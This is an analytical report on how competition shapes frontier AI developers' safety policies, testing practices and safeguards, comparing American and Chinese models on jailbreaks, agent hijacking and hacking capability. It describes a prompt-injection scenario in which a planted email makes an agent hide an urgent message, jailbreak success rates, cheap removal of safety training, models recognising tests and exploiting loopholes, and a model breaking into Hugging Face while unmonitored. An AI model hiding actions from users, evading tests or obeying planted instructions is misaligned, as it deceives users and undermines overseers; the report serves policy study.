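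The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards before going further. If the safeguards weren't ready, the original text required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as PC Gamer quotes it. Later versions changed both the promise and the exception for rivals.

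| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic may loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic doesn't train or release the model | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
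| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic promises stronger safeguards only if rivals have them too or it has a clear lead |

Williams and Freund point out that the exception in version 2.0 already made every commitment conditional. But it was in a footnote, and Anthropic let people go on believing that the promise was binding. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's default was strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had none. Version 3.0 makes weaker safeguards the default, and Anthropic will raise them if rivals do the same. For instance, security at RAND's SL4, the first level meant to stop state attackers, went from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. Version 3.0 kept the safeguards already in use.

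Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for loosening the company's safeguards. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company issued a statement blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

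Anthropic had other reasons as well. In its post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) says its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Williams and Freund add that, because crossing a threshold could trigger a costly pause, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed it.

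Most of these difficulties matter because a developer that waits for better tests and stronger security loses revenue and may be overtaken by rivals. A company with no rivals would still lose revenue and face complaints from investors, but it could wait without being overtaken. Competition was therefore probably decisive, though commercial impatience could have produced some of the same change.

This is the clearest case on record, but Anthropic weakened only a promise about future safeguards, and did so in anticipation of a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen".

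Version 3.0 also contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
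- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, it will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation most likely to produce a race. Anthropic's position resembles that of Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which stop only if they see their rival stop. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is secretive. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic's version history, 2026), but this addition doesn't oblige it to pause.

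It is harder to show that competition caused earlier changes. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it edited a footnote so that its next security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that theft by them hardly affected the risks the standard was meant to address. The timing suggests that the company couldn't have met the old requirement by launch day. No public evidence shows whether it would have postponed the launch if OpenAI and Google had been further behind.

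Reactions to version 3.0 varied. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. They also welcomed its new risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. Their main worry is that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

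### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

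The clause has some logic, because if a criminal can already download an equally capable model that refuses nothing, OpenAI's filters prevent little harm and still get in the way of honest customers. But two of the conditions are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous model is freely available, it is easy to argue that another adds little risk. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which is easy if that developer is the most careless in the industry. If three companies' safeguards score 9, 8 and 4 out of 10, the first could drop to 5 and still meet this condition, and so could the second if it has the same clause.

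Other frameworks have also taken competitors' actions into account. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In a framework published the same month, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. By that standard, a model becomes more acceptable once a competitor has released one that is equally dangerous.

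These clauses show that developers expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards and planned for it, but not that any developer has lowered a safeguard. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, so outsiders should be able to tell if the company uses it.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, o3. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough as OpenAI tried to keep its competitive edge. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's updated framework, with its clause about rivals, came out shortly after these reports.

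OpenAI responded that automation had made testing more efficient. This is plausible up to a point, since a program can try more prompts in a day than a team could in weeks. The company also now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and a small update may not need six months of tests. But one of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into testing.

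Testing has also become harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, finds that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Evaluators therefore need more time than they did in 2023 to get reliable results.

In an earlier case, OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees later told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the main safety tests into one week to meet the date. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. If the employees are right, this case meets the test better than o3 does, because the deadline was clearly connected to a competitor.

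Several developers have also released models before publishing the safety report that usually accompanies them.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later | First release was limited to one group of subscribers |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later | The release was experimental |
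| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at launch | It wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

When a report is late, customers and outside researchers can't check the tests when the model goes on sale, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. Google and xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they handled such risks. None of the explanations for the delays mentions a competitor. The companies could have been rushing, or they could have assigned too few people to the paperwork.

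On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had promised a report on whether models like Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and published it five days after the launch. Anthropic had concluded that the model fell short of its next threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The shared launch date suggests that the companies were watching each other, but it doesn't show that either skipped a test.

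In a worse lapse, OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on one of its models when the model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. This lapse came from a misjudgement that a company without competitors could also have made.

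### The Defense Department and its suppliers

Governments can press for looser safeguards too, and often cite competition with other governments when they do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Companies also use the argument. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

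A government that buys AI can go further and ask a developer to remove particular limits. On 9 January 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. The department told officials to aim to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Within 180 days, AI contracts were to permit "any lawful use", which would stop suppliers from adding their own restrictions. The department accepted the risk of imperfectly aligned models, meaning ones that don't reliably do what people intend, because it judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater.

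Anthropic already had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and insisted that the department not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Officials said they had no plans to do either, but that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept any lawful use.

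Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy the same day, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* covered both stories. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped its pledge to please the department, because a complete rewrite must have taken much longer than the ultimatum allowed, and it didn't change either of the disputed limits.

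Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. In March Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel order.

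The department could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. xAI had already agreed to any lawful use on classified networks. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. The company accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said that the contract and its technical controls ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. After an outcry from users and employees, Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added explicit wording against spying on Americans.

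The department, a customer, asked for looser limits, and the presence of rivals made its threat credible. But Anthropic, the developer under the most pressure, kept its limits, and OpenAI tightened its terms within days. The department also had leverage that didn't depend on rivalry. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it and would have worked just as well on a sole supplier. Anthropic's refusal also won it customers, and that weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

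Officials have also demanded more restrictions. In June 2026, the US government ordered limits on Claude Fable 5 days after Anthropic released it to the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### Higher standards and delayed models

Developers compete on reputation as well as speed, and Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top". The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies installed filters against biological weapons similar to its own. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models that year after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

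Anthropic takes credit for its rivals' safety frameworks, but here too there are other explanations. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its 2023 summit, and sixteen companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May explaining how it complies with the Californian and European rules. A company must meet these requirements even if its rivals behave badly, although it still decides much of what its framework contains.

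Delays that cost developers money are the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release in April 2026. In August, OpenAI found that its then-unreleased model Astra might be able to discover and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that the company stopped some internal work on the model and delayed its wider release.

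Ten days later OpenAI slowed down further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power required. On the same chips, work that used to take 100 days would take about 120, so a competitor without the monitoring would finish about 20 days sooner.

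OpenAI accepted the delay even though Anthropic and Google were close behind or ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always overrides safety. But the delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking and described the safeguards planned for its release. By October the public was using it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would place on OpenAI's rivals a burden that only OpenAI had begun to take on.

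### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic argues that a careful developer does more good by continuing to build frontier models than by stopping, because a company that fell behind would lose its ability to study the most capable models and its influence on rivals and policymakers in Washington. The filters that other developers copied support this argument, since a company without a competitive model would have found it harder to show that such filters work at scale.

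The argument depends on the company being more careful than whoever would take its customers, and on its presence not making other developers hurry. The second condition is doubtful. In Gan's model, when one developer almost stops its research, the others slow down and the danger falls. Anthropic, by contrast, expects the world to be less safe if it stops alone. But the developers in Gan's model are all equally careful, so the model leaves out the greater care that Anthropic claims to take.

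Developers could also use this argument to justify almost any concession, because they can present each one as necessary to stay close to the leader. A developer could guard against this by saying in advance which safeguards it would keep even if it fell behind. Anthropic has done so for its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund think it could have promised much more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

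On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, a coalition of critics rejected the company's reasoning in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that CAIS joined the coalition.

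The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is correct. The word "quietly" is unfair to version 3.0, which the company announced with a long explanation, but it fits the May 2025 footnote better. The charge includes no comparison of Anthropic's safeguards with those of OpenAI, Google or xAI, so it can't show whether the world would be safer with Anthropic out of the race.

The signatories also want different things. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include Nobel and Turing prize winners and Guillaume Verdon, a leader of a movement to speed up technology. Nate Soares, who also signed, wants to stop the race to superhuman AI. Some of those involved have ties to competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who founded CAIS, has advised xAI, which the signatory Igor Babuschkin co-founded.

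Anthropic's published defence against the charge that it weakened its pledges is the argument it made in February, that promising to pause alone could put the most careless developers in the lead. On 30 November, twelve days after the statement appeared, it still paused the general release of new advanced models on its own so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its policy hadn't required this. A pause in general release loses a developer sales, but it doesn't by itself stop the developer from training more capable models or using them in its own research.

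## How much do safeguards differ between developers?

It is hard to tell from a developer's safety policy how its model will respond when a criminal asks for help, so testers send the model such requests themselves. Since 2025, several have run the same tests on American and Chinese models. The gaps between developers are large, but they follow national borders less closely than officials on either side suggest.

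### Requests a model should refuse

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, made by OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent them plainly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

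Even 8 percent gives an attacker many opportunities, because anyone who is refused can reword the request and try again. But with a closed model, each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice and shut down the account.

In July 2026 a model from another Chinese developer did much better when users were open about their bad intentions. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

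GLM-5.2 complied far more often when requests didn't mention a motive. CAISI asked it to build working attacks on ten known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct.

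Requests to build an attack are hard to judge because security engineers also make them, to prove that a flaw is real or that a patch works. A developer of a closed model can check who is asking, but the safeguards in a downloaded model can rely only on the words of the request.

The same month, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build attacks or break into a simulated company network. They ran only a few tests. To compare ability, they also used American models with the filters switched off, so the results don't show whether an American model on public sale would have refused.

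American developers' safeguards also fail. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI's experts found a jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking question OpenAI had supplied, and they could not check OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem.

### Hijacked agents

An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by reading someone's email or changing their code. Outsiders can try to hijack it by planting instructions in whatever it reads. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

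GLM-5.2 again did better than DeepSeek's older model. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 in 2026 succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks of one type. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

A much larger comparison comes from a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with CAISI, UK AISI and several developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In one scenario, an instruction planted in a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user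 no hint of it in its reply.

The most and least resistant models were both American. Attackers hijacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5 percent of attempts, Moonshot's Kimi K2 in 4.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 139 attempts to have an even chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.5, and about 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

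A developer's safeguards can improve a lot from one model to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked most often on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53 percent) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51 percent). More capable models weren't reliably harder to hijack.

The contest's attack success rates overstate the everyday danger, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and real attackers seldom can. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, and the contest included models from all three. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which should have kept favouritism out of the attacks. Most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on. This may have made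 Kimi K2 look more resistant, since 30 percent of the replayed attacks worked on it with reasoning and 35 percent without.

### Who can remove a safeguard

None of these testers removed the refusals trained into the models' weights, but anyone who downloads a model can skip the filters and remove the refusals by retraining it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of this retraining at a few thousand dollars of computing, in a November report written with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

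The committees have a reason to stress the danger, because they want American companies to rely less on Chinese models, but researchers have removed a model's safety training for less. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues did so with a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. The largest open models are now many times bigger and cost more to retrain, but a few thousand dollars is still within the budget of a single professional hacker on RAND's scale. American open-weight models, such as those from Meta and OpenAI, are vulnerable to the same retraining.

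CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The original refusal rate hardly matters if a criminal gang is willing to retrain the model. The refusals still stop casual users and still work in products whose makers leave them in place.

Resistance to hijacking survives better because it protects the person who could remove it. A bank that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers has good reason to keep that resistance, though fine-tuning the model might weaken it by accident.

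Developers who publish weights can prepare for others to retrain their models. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and went ahead with the release after finding that this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that retraining can recover less of it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this in 2025 with text related to biological weapons, and their models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. The approach works less well for hacking, because a model needs to know how software breaks in order to repair it.

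On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Retraining can remove any refusals that Z.ai added during those weeks, but waiting lets a developer change its plans if the tests go badly.

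### Published tests and frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest index to grade companies in both countries. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows each company's overall score, where 4.0 is an A, and three of the six grades that make it up.

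| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
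| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.8 and the three Chinese companies average 0.7. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those two averages.

All five American companies have published a safety framework, and the other four haven't. But a framework doesn't guarantee much. The reviewers called xAI's danger thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure links crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, scored higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, a grade that covers safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military work. The reviewers credited Alibaba with openly disclosing how its models misbehave. They gave xAI a failing grade after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

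Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document their tests for dangerous abilities, including tests on versions of their models that don't refuse. Meta has been doing more tests, xAI's tests have large gaps, and the other four developers offer little to assess. None of the nine, including the three leaders, ran a controlled trial to see how much its flagship model would help a person do something dangerous. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fits with use inside the company, and it said many employees were already using the model before the testing finished.

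Several of the index's criteria reward agreement with the aims of the Future of Life Institute, such as endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. The index also relies mainly on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests carefully but keeps the results private will get a poor grade. The reviewers can't verify the claims that companies publish. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the institute's questionnaire.

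### What Chinese regulators put first

Chinese developers submit their safety documents to the government. Remler explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China keeps a central registry of publicly available AI products, and that developers must provide documentation and pass a security assessment before launch. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". They also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

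A standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, first issued in 2024, turns these rules into tests. It lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement, but has no separate category for weapons of mass destruction. A developer must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The developer must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, many of them on sensitive subjects such as politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

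These rules have visible effects. In November 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects and found that its Chinese answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points, and its English answers with 7 percent. Chinese developers can evidently train a model to follow a regulator's priorities. Nobody has set a comparable pass mark for refusing requests to build an attack on a browser, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests of this kind that it was given.

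China's rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so a company or a criminal in Texas who downloads Chinese weights doesn't have to register anything with Beijing.

The Chinese government's 2025 safety framework lists loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among its risks, although it is guidance and doesn't bind companies. Remler's conclusion that Chinese AI governance is an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense" is therefore too sweeping. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for frontier risks with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for hacking, biological risks, deception and self-replication, and found that none had crossed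 a red line.

The leading commercial developers have done less. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed an industry association's safety commitments, which include testing models for dangerous behaviour. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* dismissed commitments of this kind as "generic and used only as a reference". The *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted in December that Z.ai was working on a plan for existential risks. By the following summer the reviewers still found little evidence of one, and they described leaving such risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

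### How fair are the comparisons?

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's testers deserve some suspicion because their boss wants a particular result, but they later reported GLM-5.2's strengths as well as its weaknesses, which counts in their favour.

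Chinese commentators are also suspicious of the wider American literature. When the journal 文化纵横 (Beijing Cultural Review) published a translation of Remler's report, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), its editors added a note warning that the report doesn't represent objective fact. They see its list of threats as material for lobbying Washington to hold China back.

Remler uses one of CAISI's results carelessly. In June 2026 he wrote that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones, but the figure came from R1-0528, a model released in May 2025, and DeepSeek had since released V4. Google's improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro shows how quickly such a figure can go out of date.

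The language of a test may also affect the results. Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers varied a great deal between Chinese and English, and its refusals of dangerous requests might too. A model whose safety training was mostly in Chinese could score worse in an English test than in a Chinese one. The English result would still be more useful to a British hospital choosing a model.

A test can also favour a developer by accident. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against reading too much into comparisons from Gray Swan's automated hijacking test. Gray Swan trained its attacking program against Claude models, so the attacks may work less well on other models.

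The most serious objection is that the American models in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests came with their developers' filters, while the Chinese models had none. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out in the case of DeepSeek. Testing without filters realistically shows what a person gets by downloading the weights, but it is a poor measure of how carefully a Chinese developer runs its own service. DeepSeek found R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional controls, according to Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models*. Hosting companies also add filters, and Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, found that some refusal figures for Kimi K3 partly measured the provider's behaviour.

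A developer's own service isn't necessarily safer, though. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI reports getting past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time through the company's official API.

CAISI could settle much of this by testing every model with and without its developer's filters. It has already used American models with the filters off to measure hacking ability. Refusal rates for the unfiltered models would show how much of the American advantage comes from the models' training and how much from filters that a stolen copy wouldn't include.

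## How quickly do dangerous capabilities reach less guarded models, and what harm has followed?

Even good safeguards on a dangerous capability protect only until a less guarded model has the same capability. Hacking is the best example for measuring how long that takes. Britain's AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, CAISI uses some of the same tests, and enough real attacks have occurred to show what people do with the models.

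### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic didn't put the model on general sale, but gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Participants used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The company expected other developers' models to gain the same ability before long, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

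AISI's tests supported Anthropic's description. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on short tasks that usually require a human expert. AISI also tested it on a long attack called The Last Ones, in which a model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranks the gains made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest in hacking ability since the institute began testing.

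The simulated network was built with a route for the attacker and had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing the simulation shows that a model could probably take over the network of a small, badly defended company once it was inside. It is much weaker evidence that a model could do the same to a bank with a good security team.

### Measuring the lag

In a comparison published in July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. In earlier, unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI measures the lag by giving the same tasks to a new open-weight model and to older closed ones. It then finds the closed model with the most similar score and counts the months between the two release dates. The July 2026 comparison used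 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a few simulated networks.

CAISI combines the results of several tests into a single score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, the stronger one should solve about 91 percent of them. CAISI then looks for an American model with a similar score.

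The table shows the leading Chinese open models of 2026 with the closed model that each came closest to, and the lag in brackets.

| Open model | Released | Closest closed model on short tasks | Closest closed model on long simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (5 months) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (at least 7 months) |
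| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (4 months) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (almost 7 months) |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the leaders | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (5 months) |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Near Mythos Preview, April 2026, at building exploits (4 months) | No match published |

The DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 results come from AISI. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, but found that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. The match between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 is based on their average steps on The Last Ones, 17 for Kimi K3 and 16 for Opus 4.6.

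Both models in AISI's comparison lagged further on the long attack than on the short tasks. Small errors may partly explain this, because they add up over a long attack. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of completing 32 steps in a row, but at 95 percent the chance drops to 19 percent. Real models can retry a step, so the actual difference is smaller. AISI trusts the results from long attacks less because it has only a few such tests. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of its plan.

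Kimi K3's results were even more mixed, putting it three months behind, five months behind or much further behind, depending on the test. UK AISI and CAISI report that it finished The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They also tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they like, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

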